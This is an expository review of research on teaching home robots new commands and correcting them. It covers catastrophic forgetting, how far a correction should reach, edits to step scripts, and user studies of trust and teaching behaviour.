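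The researchers retrained a policy that has two parts. One predicts how the scene will look next, and the other turns that prediction into movements. They changed only the first part, so the policy learned what should happen next without learning new movements. The coached runs made up a fifth of the training samples, and the rest came from the human demonstrations originally used to train the policy.

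After this training, the policy succeeded in 59.3% of 1,080 runs in new scenes without a coach, up from 47.4%. Adding the same amount of human demonstrations instead raised the success rate only to 49.4%, and training on the policy's own uncoached successes raised it to 51.9%. Most of the gain depended on relabelling, since training on the coached runs with their step-by-step instructions left in raised the rate only to 51.7%. Success at heating a mug rose from 41.7% to 86.7%, but four of the 18 tasks did not improve.

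The 59.3% came from a coach that received a description of every object's state from the simulator. When the coach had only camera images, as it would have in a home, the result was 56.8%, still higher than the alternatives.

The coach was also given a list of possible steps for each task, in wording that the policy understood, so it only had to choose the first unfinished step and didn't have to break down the task itself. A user's decomposition is this kind of list. The owner of a home robot could explain a chore once, and a model could then coach the policy through it in simulation until the command worked by itself. Tao and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would require a good simulation of the owner's kitchen.

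### When no known step contains the movement

None of these methods adds a new movement, such as the stroke that spreads butter. For tasks that involve continuous contact, Tziafas and Kasaei suggest that LRLL's lessons also include video or guiding the arm by hand.

The sandwich robot in *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue* asks for a demonstration at this point. Participants steered the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves in all directions, and gave as few as three demonstrations. Training then took about five hours, so participants came back at least a day later to try the new skill. It worked for all 16 of them, and the robot completed 13 of the 16 sandwiches without help.

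Teaching took a lot of the user's time. In the first session, participants spent an average of about 19 minutes dealing with the robot, compared with about three minutes for a version that asked them to do the missing step themselves. In the second session, the taught robot took less than a minute of their time, and the other version took a little over two. At that rate, users would recover the time spent teaching after about a dozen sandwiches. Teaching a movement is therefore worthwhile for a daily chore but not for one done twice a year.

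The researchers also had to make the tasks easier. They attached special tools to the arm and programmed the robot to pick them up from fixed positions. They left out picking up soft objects because beginners found it too hard to teach, and cutting because the robot's safety software stopped the arm when the blade hit the board.

A newly trained movement can also be dangerous. In pilot tests of another learning method, GMM-LoRA, the robot crashed into the table twice, once while reaching for a bowl. The arm tended to move fast and jerkily, and the researchers decided the method was unsafe to use around participants. They suspect it doesn't work well when the network controls the joints directly, since it did better in simulations with a different form of control.

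This kind of failure is much less likely when a lesson only combines existing steps. A bad decomposition can make the robot do the wrong thing, but each movement still comes from a tested skill. A new movement hasn't been tested in this way, and the user can't tell from three good demonstrations how the network will move the arm when the bowl is a few centimetres further away.

### Forgetting after an update

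Training a network on a new skill can damage its old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training measures the network's error on the new examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the old skills aren't among the examples, nothing in this process protects them. For one small training step, the effect on an old skill is roughly

```
change in old error ≈ −η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new)
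```

Here L_old and L_new are the errors on the old and new skills, and η is the step size. Each gradient, ∇L, is the direction of change in the weights that increases that error fastest. Each step in learning the new skill also improves the old one if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes it worse if they point in opposite directions.

The sandwich robot avoids this by freezing its main network and training only an adapter for the new skill, which holds about 2% of the weights. In one set of simulated tasks, retraining the whole network on new skills reduced success on the old ones to zero, while the version with adapters still succeeded on the old ones about 74% of the time. In the user study, the robot performed 44 of 48 existing skills correctly after its lesson, the same number as the version that had learned nothing.

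Freezing the network can make learning harder. In another simulation with five demonstrations per skill, the fully retrained network reached 95% on the new skills, while the frozen network with adapters reached about 78%. With separate adapters, the robot also has to choose the right one for each command, and practice at spreading butter won't improve how it spreads jam.

Another way to protect old skills is replay, which mixes old recordings into the new training data. *RECALL* (2026) measured its effect on a vision-language-action policy that learned from recordings of recoveries from mistakes. After training on the new recordings alone, the best version succeeded in 56.4% of the tasks it was supposed to retain, compared with 95.6% with replay. Training on the new recordings alone also failed to teach the new tasks, where success was 0.4%, compared with 49.2% with replay. A recovery shows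 only part of a task, so without replay the policy had presumably lost the abilities it needed for the rest.

Replay requires the old data. The manufacturer has it, but a robot in someone's kitchen probably doesn't, and training on all of it would take far longer than training on three demonstrations. This favours sending lessons to the manufacturer, which makes updates slower and takes control of them away from the user.

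Forgetting also occurs outside simulation. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when researchers trained a policy on successive sets of real-world demonstrations without any protection against it.

A policy can also lose much of what it learned before it was trained to control a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it on robot movements. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), this reduced one model's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score around 50%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise objects. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary picture questions into the training didn't prevent the decline.

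This loss of general knowledge matters for teaching because users rely on such knowledge when they explain things. *Actions as Language* (2025) limited the loss by describing the robot's movements in words, which the original model could already process, and training only adapters. In one test, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from Pokémon. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a version that used special codes for movements.

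Other recent results on forgetting are more encouraging. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that policies retain useful knowledge of earlier tasks even when their performance drops. The researchers swapped parts between versions of a policy from before and after it learned a new task, and measured how much retraining the policy needed to regain its best performance on the old one. If brief retraining is enough, forgetting is a smaller problem for the manufacturer. Until the robot is retrained, though, it can still fail at the old task in a user's home, because the retained knowledge isn't producing the right movement.

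Forgetting also depends on the training method. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a large pretrained policy learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, which builds on actions the policy tried itself. Forgetting returned with supervised training, in which the policy copies demonstrations. Copying pushes the policy towards every demonstrated action, including ones it would almost never have chosen, which can require larger changes to the weights.

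Unfortunately, a user's demonstration is suited to copying, while reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, which are more practical in a simulator than in a kitchen. For a movement shown only three times, an adapter is probably the safer choice, even if the robot learns the movement slightly less well.

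## Correcting a behaviour the robot already has

A correction is a lesson that changes a behaviour the robot already has. For example, a user might tell a robot that already knows "wash" to leave the tap running for longer. Correcting a command is riskier than teaching a new one, because the change could break a behaviour that worked at least some of the time.

When a user corrects the robot during a task, the software has to determine what the user is objecting to and whether the robot should remember the correction. Some corrections apply only at that moment. If a user says "left a bit" while the arm is moving, the arm can move left without the robot storing anything.

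### What the user is objecting to

Sometimes the robot fails because it has misread the instruction. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two policies on simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, misread half of the instructions it failed on. When told to take the middle bowl, for instance, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle bowl in the row. A correction has to change which bowl the policy interprets the words to mean.

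A robot can also understand a request but choose the wrong steps or put them in the wrong order. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes an arm that has to put scissors in a drawer and reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut. The user says "You should open the drawer first", and a language model rewrites the plan. If the arm then misses the handle, the user says "Move a little bit to the right", which changes a distance but not the plan. The paper's system, DROC, uses the language model to distinguish these two kinds of correction before responding. It also looks up earlier remarks when it needs them to interpret a correction such as "a bit more".

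Errors of distance, speed or force are the easiest to fix with a sentence. In Kwon and colleagues' system, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds a push to the policy's own movements. The researchers tested this on a real arm after moving its base, which made it miss its grasps. With corrections, successful pick-and-place trials rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with a new one. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed every time, with or without a correction, because the policy never got past the first step and the added push can't supply the missing steps.

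Words aren't always the best way to correct a quantity. In *MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026), visitors to a trade fair could correct an industrial arm by touch, by voice or on a screen. They tended to push the arm for small adjustments and to speak for requests such as "avoid the red box". They used the screen to compare the path before and after a change. These are the researchers' impressions, not counts, but they are plausible because few people can confidently specify a distance as exact as eleven millimetres.

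The user may also object to a movement that succeeded, because it went against something the robot had no way of knowing, such as an unstated preference. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records separately whether an action worked and whether it was acceptable. In one simulated test, the robot physically completed 108 of 120 jobs, but only 96 met both the job's goal and the hidden requirement. The separation also stops the robot from learning false preferences. For example, if a glass slips from the gripper on the way to a shelf, the robot doesn't take the user's annoyance as an objection to the shelf.

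Users' corrections can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that is looking for a saltshaker when the user says it is in a certain cabinet. With no evidence either way, believing and ignoring the user each have an expected penalty of 0.5 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.25 for asking again and 0.10 for looking. The robot therefore opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction. Looking settles the matter because the simulation lists everything in an open cabinet. The robot can't check preferences this way, such as whether someone wants drinks near their laptop, so for those it has to rely on what the user tells it.

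### How far "not there" reaches

Zhang and colleagues call the range of situations a correction should apply to its reach. In their example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person working there says "Not there." Suppose the robot later brings other things to the same table, with the laptop in the same place. Where it puts them depends on what it took the correction to cover:

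| What "not there" covers | The same glass, next day | A mug of tea | A notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| This delivery only | Beside the laptop | Beside the laptop | Beside the laptop |
| This glass | Elsewhere | Beside the laptop | Beside the laptop |
| Any drink | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Beside the laptop |
| Anything, always | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |

Most people would probably mean any drink, but the two words fit every row. "There" is also ambiguous, since it could mean beside the laptop or near the edge. If the laptop moves to the centre of the table, the original spot becomes acceptable only under the first reading.

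If the robot interprets a correction too narrowly, the user soon notices, because it makes the same mistake with the tea and the user has to object again. An interpretation that is too broad can go unnoticed for months, because the robot only stops putting glasses on a usable part of the table, and nobody comments on their absence.

Early systems for correcting policies by voice didn't address how broadly a correction should apply. In *No, to the Right*, by Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), users steered an arm with a joystick while talking to it. Saying "tilt down a little bit" changed what the joystick did, and the user pressed a button to cancel the correction once the arm had tilted enough, so each correction was temporary. In a study with 12 people, this system completed more tasks than either a system that accepted only a single instruction or one that worked without the joystick.

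In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) let a spoken correction override the robot's high-level policy immediately, and later retrained the policy on those corrections to make them last. On long two-armed tasks such as packing a bag, live corrections raised success from 15% to 50%, and retraining raised it from 15% to 45% without anyone present to correct the robot. But the network inferred from its camera images when each correction applied, so a user could neither see nor set those conditions.

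DROC stored its lessons as text and applied some more widely than others. It could apply a user's preferences and the limits of the robot's body to every task, but it reused a grasp position only for similar tasks and similar-looking objects. New tasks that depended on a known preference needed 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 for a version that reused saved plans, though the researchers ran only three trials of each scenario. Lessons can also go out of date. For example, DROC stored the fact that the white shelf was full, which is true only until somebody takes a book off it.

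Repeating a correction can do harm even within the same task. Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction in all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave. It rescued 5 of the 9 attempts that would have failed but spoiled 8 of the 41 that would have succeeded. On the real arm, replaying the correction every time worked well because the arm missed in much the same way on each attempt.

More recent systems try to learn the reach. The robot in CRAFT gets only yes-or-no verdicts on what it has done. If it has already had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it follows that memory. Otherwise it combines three predictors: memories of similar scenes, a set of about 1,800 possible rules, and a simple statistical model for requirements that the rules can't express. Each predictor's influence depends on how well it predicted earlier verdicts:

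```
weight ∝ starting weight × the product of the probabilities
         it gave to the verdicts that followed
```

Suppose the rules gave each of three verdicts a probability of 0.8, while memory gave each only 0.5. The rules start with a weight of 0.6 and memory with 0.2, so after the three verdicts their weights are proportional to 0.6 × 0.8³ = 0.307 and 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025. The rules now have about 12 times the influence of memory, so the robot will probably generalise its next correction more widely.

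At 150 simulated sites, CRAFT's method took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs in new situations, compared with 15.1 for memory alone. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a language-model agent adapted from CarryOn, which keeps notes on the user and the scene. While the user's requirements stayed fixed, CRAFT's method did 56 of 60 jobs acceptably and the agent did 49, partly because the agent sometimes ran out of time. CRAFT's method did badly when the requirements changed without notice, managing 17 of 30 jobs compared with the agent's 22. A program supplied both the requirements and the feedback, and real users are likely to be less consistent.

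*OopsieRecover* (2026) turns a correction into a small program that detects a particular mistake and steers the policy away from it. The robot reached 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for fine-tuning a policy on the same number. A single correction about not hitting a coffee machine's steam handle also prevented the collision in all ten new scenes. But a person was driving the arm towards the handle in every one of those trials, so they can't show whether the correction would also keep the robot from touching the handle when it was supposed to, for instance to clean it.

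### Editing the steps of a stored command

If the robot stores commands as readable steps, the user can say exactly what to change. *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills* (Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework for this. Each stored skill is a script with typed slots, a list of steps, conditions that must hold before and during the action, and conditions that will hold afterwards. A user can insert, delete or replace any step or condition, and the edited script works immediately.

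In one demonstration, a robot passing a knife moved it straight forward and dropped it out of the instructor's reach. The instructor, Brad, told it to replace that step:

```
pass(giver, receiver, object) =
    find object
    grasp object
    move object up
    move object forward     ->  move object toward receiver
    release object
```

Brad mentioned only himself and a knife, but the script has slots for the receiver and the object, so the correction now automatically applies to any receiver and any object. That suited Brad, though a household that wanted knives passed differently from spoons would need a separate command, because these scripts can't contain an "if".

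An edit can also produce a new command. Brad explained that showing him the knife was like passing it without letting go, and the robot stored "show" as a separate command, leaving "pass" unchanged. In another case, the steps were correct but the robot lacked a fact it needed. It had picked up the knife but refused to hand it over, because its script for picking up didn't include that it would then be holding the object. After Brad added this, the robot could use the two actions together.

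Frasca and colleagues compared 450 automatic edits with edits made by hand, and all of them matched, which shows that the software makes the change it receives. To test whether users ask for the right change, the researchers showed 31 people online three videos of robots making mistakes, such as throwing cutlery away with the leftovers. Between 77% and 93% picked the right correction from a list, depending on the video. Most wanted to give corrections in ordinary language (53% to 67%), and at least 93% said they would trust a robot more if they could modify its behaviour. Only 57% to 60% wanted it to improve itself without being told.

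None of the respondents edited a robot's behaviour or lived with the result, so their answers reflect what they expect to like. The most useful finding may be that 90% to 93% wanted the robot to tell them if a change might affect its other behaviours.

### Editing the features the robot takes into account

Not every correction concerns a step. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot should still pick up the cup and bring it over, but along a different path. Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, describe FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that handles such corrections by editing the robot's list of features. A feature is a measurable property of the scene, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. The robot chooses the path with the highest score:

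```
score(path) = Σ weight × total value of the feature along the path
```

FLEX uses the user's words to decide which features belong in this sum, and demonstrations to set the weights. For each correction, a language model works through three operations:

- **Add** creates a feature if the existing ones don't cover what the user said, such as distance from the laptop.
- **Generalise** looks for the purpose behind the correction and widens a feature to match, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
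- **Mask** removes features that don't matter for the task.

The researchers' coffee example shows why a robot needs all three. A user first tells the robot to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking that the bowl matters, and FLEX adds a feature for it. When a laptop appears, the user warns the robot about it, and FLEX adds a second feature. Then the bowl ends up next to the laptop, so the bowl feature pulls the cup towards the laptop while the laptop feature pushes it away. The user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX masks the bowl feature.

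Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, but only because avoiding the laptop also keeps it away from the phone. The user is satisfied and doesn't see that the robot's features fail to cover the phone until someone removes the laptop and the robot moves the cup over the phone. After one more correction, FLEX widens the feature to cover electronics.

Lee and colleagues compared FLEX with a method that could only add features, one that began with a long list and could only remove them, and one that had a language model rewrite the whole list. In simple navigation tasks that required all three operations, FLEX scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. The others scored between 0.69 and 0.83. Over sequences of five corrections with a simulated arm, FLEX usually learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods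 got worse as corrections accumulated.

The scoring formula helps explain the decline. If the bowl and the laptop stand together during the demonstrations, any path that is far from one is far from the other. A weight of 1 on the laptop and 0 on the bowl then scores those paths much the same as 0.5 on each, so the demonstrations don't determine which weights are right. Once somebody moves the bowl, the equal weights send the cup on a needless detour around it and slightly too close to the laptop. Each irrelevant feature on the list gives the software another way to fit the same few demonstrations with weights that produce wrong paths later.

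Twelve people then tried FLEX, the add-only method and the remove-only method, typing five corrections for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, for understanding what they wanted and for leaving other things alone. The difference between FLEX and the remove-only method was significant only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly. The participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. They were also correcting it towards a preference the researchers had chosen, and people correcting a robot towards their own preferences might give vaguer corrections.

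FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to decide how widely a correction should apply. In Chu's *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (2026), Dennler explains that the training data for such models includes many accounts of people ruining phones and computers with liquid. This works for preferences that most people share, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for personal or unusual ones. For example, if an owner worries about a laptop but not about a broken phone, the robot would still avoid both. The test scenes also labelled each object with properties such as "electronic", which a robot in a home would have to work out for itself.

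The operations also introduce errors. In separate tests, adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these edits may be harmless, but a household that corrects its robot every day would accumulate a fair number of them.

### When other commands use the corrected one

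A correction can also spread through the commands that people have built on the old behaviour. Suppose a user has taught the robot to pick things up gently and then used that command in later lessons:

```
pick up gently <object> =
    move the hand to <object> slowly
    close the gripper with light force
    lift slowly

put away <object> =
    pick up gently <object>
    go to the cupboard
    put <object> in the cupboard

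clear the table =
    put away each object on the table
```

After the robot cracks an egg, the user tells it to use a lighter grip when it picks things up gently. The next egg survives, but "put away" now uses the lighter grip too, and so does "clear the table", whose only step doesn't mention picking anything up. A casserole dish that the old grip could barely hold now slips and breaks. The user never changed "clear the table" and had no reason to test it again.

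Correcting a taught command can break later commands that use it. Frasca and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a robot that has learned to squat but finishes with its arms still raised. Brad corrects this by adding a step to lower them. If someone had already built an exercise of repeated squats with the hands up, the correction would ruin it. This can happen in any system where a new command stores a call to an earlier one, as in Vocal Sandbox. Voxelurn bans redefining its core language, which protects the primitives but not taught commands.

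Their software has a partial safeguard. If an edit changes a script's slots, preconditions or stated effects, the software keeps the original as well, so commands that rely on it still work. Otherwise it overwrites the original. The egg correction would overwrite the original, because the robot is holding the object after either version and the script probably doesn't list grip force as an effect. Frasca and colleagues left detecting such conflicts to future work.

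One option is to update every command that uses the corrected one. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) takes this approach for software agents: an edited skill becomes a new version, and only the newest version runs. A user who corrects the grip once doesn't have to correct it again for eggs. However, every command that uses the grip then needs retesting. If 30 commands use it, directly or through other commands, and each handles ten kinds of object, a full check takes 300 trials. Rerunning a few old tasks, as LYRA does, takes fewer trials but is less thorough.

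Skills stored in a neural network are harder to update safely. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that repairing a language model's skill to work better in combination with others largely erased the skill itself. The paper suggests that when one skill is replaced, the skills trained alongside it should be retested. It studied language models, not robots, but robot policies can also forget old skills when retrained.

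The alternative is for each command to keep its own copy of the steps it was taught with, so "put away" keeps its original grip. Karamcheti and colleagues' parser in effect does this by writing the primitives into each new command. A correction then doesn't break older commands that worked. However, the robot will still crack an egg when it puts one away, and the user has to make the same correction in every command that handles eggs. "Pick up gently" also ends up meaning different things in different chores, which is hard to explain to a user who thought they had fixed it.

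Frozen steps still depend on hardware and software that can change. New gripper pads or a manufacturer's update to the "close the gripper" primitive could change what an old copy does. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes this problem in software agents. When the underlying software changes, their stored skills can go out of date without producing an error that would prompt a repair.

Better records would make either choice safer. *SkillOps* (2026), also about software agents, stores each skill with its preconditions, a check on its result and the ways it is known to fail, and maps how skills relate to one another. A robot with similar records could list the commands that use "pick up gently" and notice that one of them handles objects over two kilograms, but it would still miss any requirement nobody had written down.

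Neither policy suits every correction. If the user says never to carry a knife with the blade pointing outwards, every command should change at once, because an old copy that still does so is dangerous. A new preference about how fast to lift things can wait until the user has seen it work. For the egg, the best correction is probably a narrower one that lightens the grip only for fragile things. The robot could find this out before it changes anything by asking, "Should I also hold the casserole dish more lightly when I clear the table?"

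## What users teach and what they think the robot has learned

A robot's ability to learn commands is useful only if people teach it some and then rely on them. Paid online workers who used Karamcheti and colleagues' 2020 system taught it new commands, but on average they still typed about one command for every action.

### Five tasks in a row

The researchers recruited 40 workers through Mechanical Turk, 20 to use the researchers' parser and 20 to use a baseline. Each worker got one of seven types of household task and completed five tasks of that type in a row, with different objects and surroundings. The simplest type was moving an object from one place to another. Other types involved moving two objects, using a container, looking at something under a lamp, or cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. The workers used a simplified web page with no 3D kitchen.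 They earned $5 for the job, which took 23 minutes on average.

Both groups followed the same teaching procedure. The baseline's parser used a simple grammar for basic commands and a sequence-to-sequence network for everything else.

Karamcheti and colleagues tracked three measures over the five tasks. They counted the different commands each system had stored, starting from the 44 built-in examples, and calculated the average number of primitives each command produced. To see whether teaching saved users effort, they also divided the number of commands a user typed by the number of actions the task required. In a 12-action task, a user who dictates every action scores 1, and one who finishes with three commands scores 0.25.

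In both groups, the number of stored commands and the number of primitives per command went up. But the third measure settled close to 1 for both systems, and only slightly below it for the new parser. Users could get below 1 without teaching anything, because the parser splits sentences at "and", so "go to the apple and pick it up" counts as one command for two actions. Because the measure is an average, someone who used a taught command successfully but gave several others that failed could also score the same as someone who dictated every step.

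The baseline's records show the drift more directly. Its simple grammar handled 713 of the 793 commands that the system interpreted, or about 90%, which left few for its network. The experiment was therefore a weak test of which parser learned better.

Cooling an object and putting it away was one of the most demanding types of task, requiring at least 12 basic commands compared with four for moving something. On these tasks, three users of the new parser taught many more commands than the baseline's users and reused them. By the fifth task, they needed about one command for every five actions, or two or three commands for a 12-action chore.

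With only three people, one quick learner could account for most of the result, and with seven task types, one type might look this good by luck. Karamcheti and colleagues say they would need more users before drawing conclusions. The direction of the result makes sense, though. A taught command can save up to 11 commands each time someone cools an object, but at most three when they just move one, and these workers had only four more tasks in which to make up for the effort of teaching.

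### Why people went back to single steps

Karamcheti and colleagues suspect that trust was also a problem. Someone who has taught the robot to "wash the coffee mug" expects it to be able to "wash the tomato" straight away, and perhaps to "clean the plate". The system was built to handle "wash the tomato", but "clean the plate" changes the verb as well as the object and isn't guaranteed to work. Users can't see which of these the robot has learned. When a taught command fails, they go back to commands they know will work.

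This fits the results, but the paper reports no interviews and doesn't count how many people stopped using their lessons after a failure. The researchers also offer a simpler explanation, that dictating a short task is quicker than teaching it. People building with Voxelurn came to rely mostly on the language they had taught, which is consistent with either explanation. They worked on larger projects, so definitions saved them more typing, but they could also see what a command would do before accepting it.

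In *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots* (Tyshka and Louie, 2023), fourteen people taught a talking robot to work as a hotel concierge, once by explaining the job in spoken steps and once by acting it out with a researcher playing the guest. When the robot misheard a phrase, some teachers corrected it as many as seven times instead of moving on. Others broke the job down further than the software could follow. One told the robot to listen for a response. When it asked how to do that, the teacher told it to wait for the guest to say something, and the robot asked how to wait. Some people lost patience and gave up before they had taught all six parts of the job.

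The most common, though less visible, difficulty with spoken steps was that the robot made one service depend on another. Teachers would explain how to check a guest in and then how to describe the hotel's amenities, thinking of these as separate services. The robot often stored the second as something to do only after the guest had asked about checking in, so a guest who asked only about the amenities got no useful answer. For several teachers this happened so often that the robot could perform only the first part of its job.

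Nine of the 14 preferred acting the job out, mostly because it was easier. The five who preferred spoken steps tended to like seeing what the robot had learned and being able to correct what it had misheard. Robots taught in steps responded appropriately 47.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for those taught by acting. When the researchers disregarded speech-recognition errors, the robots taught by acting did better, at 60.8% compared with 54.5%. Programming experience didn't predict success with either method, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group this small.

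A robot using a current language model would recognise speech better and could probably wait for an answer. It would still have to determine whether "then tell them about the amenities" describes the next step or the next topic. Tyshka and Louie suggest that the robot ask whether a behaviour belongs only to the current part of the job or should happen whenever a guest raises the subject.

### Relying on a lesson nobody has tried

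Users may also make the opposite mistake to avoiding a command that works, and trust one they have never tested. Someone might teach "wash" with a mug, hear the robot confirm that it has learned the command, and leave it alone with the wine glasses. The robot could break the glasses, which is worse than the time a user loses by avoiding a working command. Misplaced trust is also harder to study, because everything looks fine until the robot fails.

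In the small experiment described in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught a robot the Hokey Pokey, and the robot said something after each movement they demonstrated. Five participants reported that these remarks made them think it understood well, until it started making mistakes. Four partly blamed themselves for the mistakes, for example because they might have skipped a move. When a robot says "OK" after a lesson, it may mean only that the robot has registered the words, but the teacher can easily take it as a sign of understanding.

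People can even think a robot is learning when it isn't. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They took the studies from the reference list of a single paper and don't present the result as a systematic review. In three of the studies, the robot's responses or gaze made it seem to be learning, although the lessons didn't change its underlying model. Dallas and colleagues call this an "illusion of perceived learning". The teachers still adapted to help the robot learn, exaggerating their actions or changing their timing.

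The risk probably grows over time. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that people become more confident with each uneventful use, even while the robot's hardware wears out or its software changes. On this view, the main concern is users who have already taken hundreds of objects from the robot's hand without a problem, and a single-session study can't include such users. The paper recommends structured first sessions in which new owners experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised.

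These findings suggest that people are likely to overtrust taught commands, but the evidence is indirect. None of these works measured how often people rely on a new command without trying it first, or what happens when they do. Measuring this would require a robot good enough for people to trust and several months in their homes.

### What the teacher meant

Both mistakes start with a difference between what the teacher thinks the robot learned and what it actually learned. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure this difference during teaching. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot a sudoku-like puzzle by showing it three pieces at a time. The pieces varied in colour, shape and size. Three blue pieces taught the robot "blue", and three pieces of different shapes taught it that shapes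 should differ.

Participants weren't told these rules and had to work them out. With each lesson they also typed what they were trying to teach, which the robot never saw. A language model compared this with what the robot had learned and calculated a mismatch score:

```
mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned)
               / (concepts learned)
```

The mismatch score was 1 if the robot learned nothing. It was also 1 if someone wanted to teach "large" but showed three small pieces, because the robot learned "small". The formula doesn't penalise a lesson that is only partly learned. Suppose someone wants to teach that both colours and shapes should differ, but two of the pieces they show have the same shape. The robot learns only the colour rule, and the formula gives a mismatch of 0, though the paper's worked example gives 0.5. A robot's owner would most need to hear about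 the missing rule, because they believe they have already taught it.

One group of 50 received feedback based on their mismatch scores, another was told only whether the last lesson had taught the robot anything, and the third got neither. All three could watch the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth lesson. The groups scored 80.9%, 73.4% and 68.3% of the maximum, respectively. The improvement over no feedback is convincing, but the advantage over the simpler feedback only just reached significance in a one-sided test.

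Even the most successful group didn't feel that they understood the robot. Asked whether they had a correct idea of how it learned, the three groups gave average ratings between 2.06 and 2.28 out of 5, with the lowest from the group that received the mismatch feedback. All three groups were very frustrated. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped mainly by not rewarding accidental lessons. If a system reports only that the robot has learned something, a teacher who has taught the wrong thing will be encouraged. A household robot should therefore say what it has learned, for example that "wash" means taking any object to the sink and running the tap, so that its owner can object.

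*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) argues for this kind of feedback more broadly, because people who can see where the robot is still uncertain can concentrate their teaching there. The review adds that this openness may increase trust, which would have helped the crowdworkers who abandoned their lessons. It helps someone who already trusts the robot too much only if it also shows what the robot can't do.

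### Trying commands before the robot moves

In ProVox, users who don't like a plan can edit or delete the commands behind it before the arm moves. Grannen and colleagues had nine people each pack three lunch bags with ProVox and three with Vocal Sandbox, which offered no such preparation. The robot fetched snacks and hand sanitiser while the participant made sandwiches, spreading the jam and cutting off the crusts.

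Packing took 11.63 minutes on average with ProVox and 18.98 with Vocal Sandbox, a 38.7% improvement. But the ProVox figure leaves out the 5.58 minutes that people spent preparing, while users of Vocal Sandbox did their teaching during the task. With preparation included, ProVox took 17.21 minutes, an improvement of about 9%. That is the fairer figure for a job done once, but someone who packs the same lunches every morning needs to prepare only once, so 38.7% is a better guide to the time saved after the first day.

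Participants accepted the robot's proposals 31.9% of the time and spent 19.0% less time giving instructions. They rated ProVox significantly higher for ease of use and helpfulness, and higher for trust, though not significantly. All participants were aged 25 to 28 and had some experience with robots, so a less experienced household might find the preparation harder.

The study didn't test whether people's trust matched what the robot could do. Checking plans in advance also depends on users thinking of the right requests to try. For example, a person who tests "pack" with three kinds of snack doesn't find out how the robot will treat a ripe peach.

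### How teaching styles differ

Researchers often test learning robots with examples they have carefully prepared themselves, but ordinary users teach much less uniformly. In *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues had 40 people teach a mobile robot the names of household objects over five laboratory sessions each. Participants put objects in front of the robot, typed the objects' names on a tablet and later asked the robot to point to them.

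None of the 25 objects got the same name from all 40 people. The apple got three different names and a red cup got 14. Ten people used one name for at least two objects, such as "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug, and seven gave the same object several names. Some names were very specific, such as "Almost Empty Yellow Honey Jar", which becomes inaccurate once the jar is empty.

The teachers also differed in how they reacted to mistakes. Half of them taught a robot whose network was trained only on the latest session's objects, so it forgot earlier ones. Its accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to 26% in the last. People with programming experience responded by showing it more pictures, averaging 11.5 per object in the last session, compared with 3.1 for the others. This didn't make their robots significantly more accurate. Extra pictures of new objects couldn't restore the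 robot's memory of old ones, which needed to be taught again. Across both groups, 18 people retaught an object that the robot had got wrong in the same session, but only six retaught one from an earlier session.

A larger version of the study added 20 people, whose robot trained on everything it had been taught. The overall difference between programmers and others was no longer significant, though it was still significant in the last two sessions with the forgetful robot. *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (2024), by Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, also reports interviews with all 60 participants. Everyone had concerns about reliability, whichever version of the robot they had taught. One person who noticed the forgetting wasn't sure whether to blame the robot or their own teaching.

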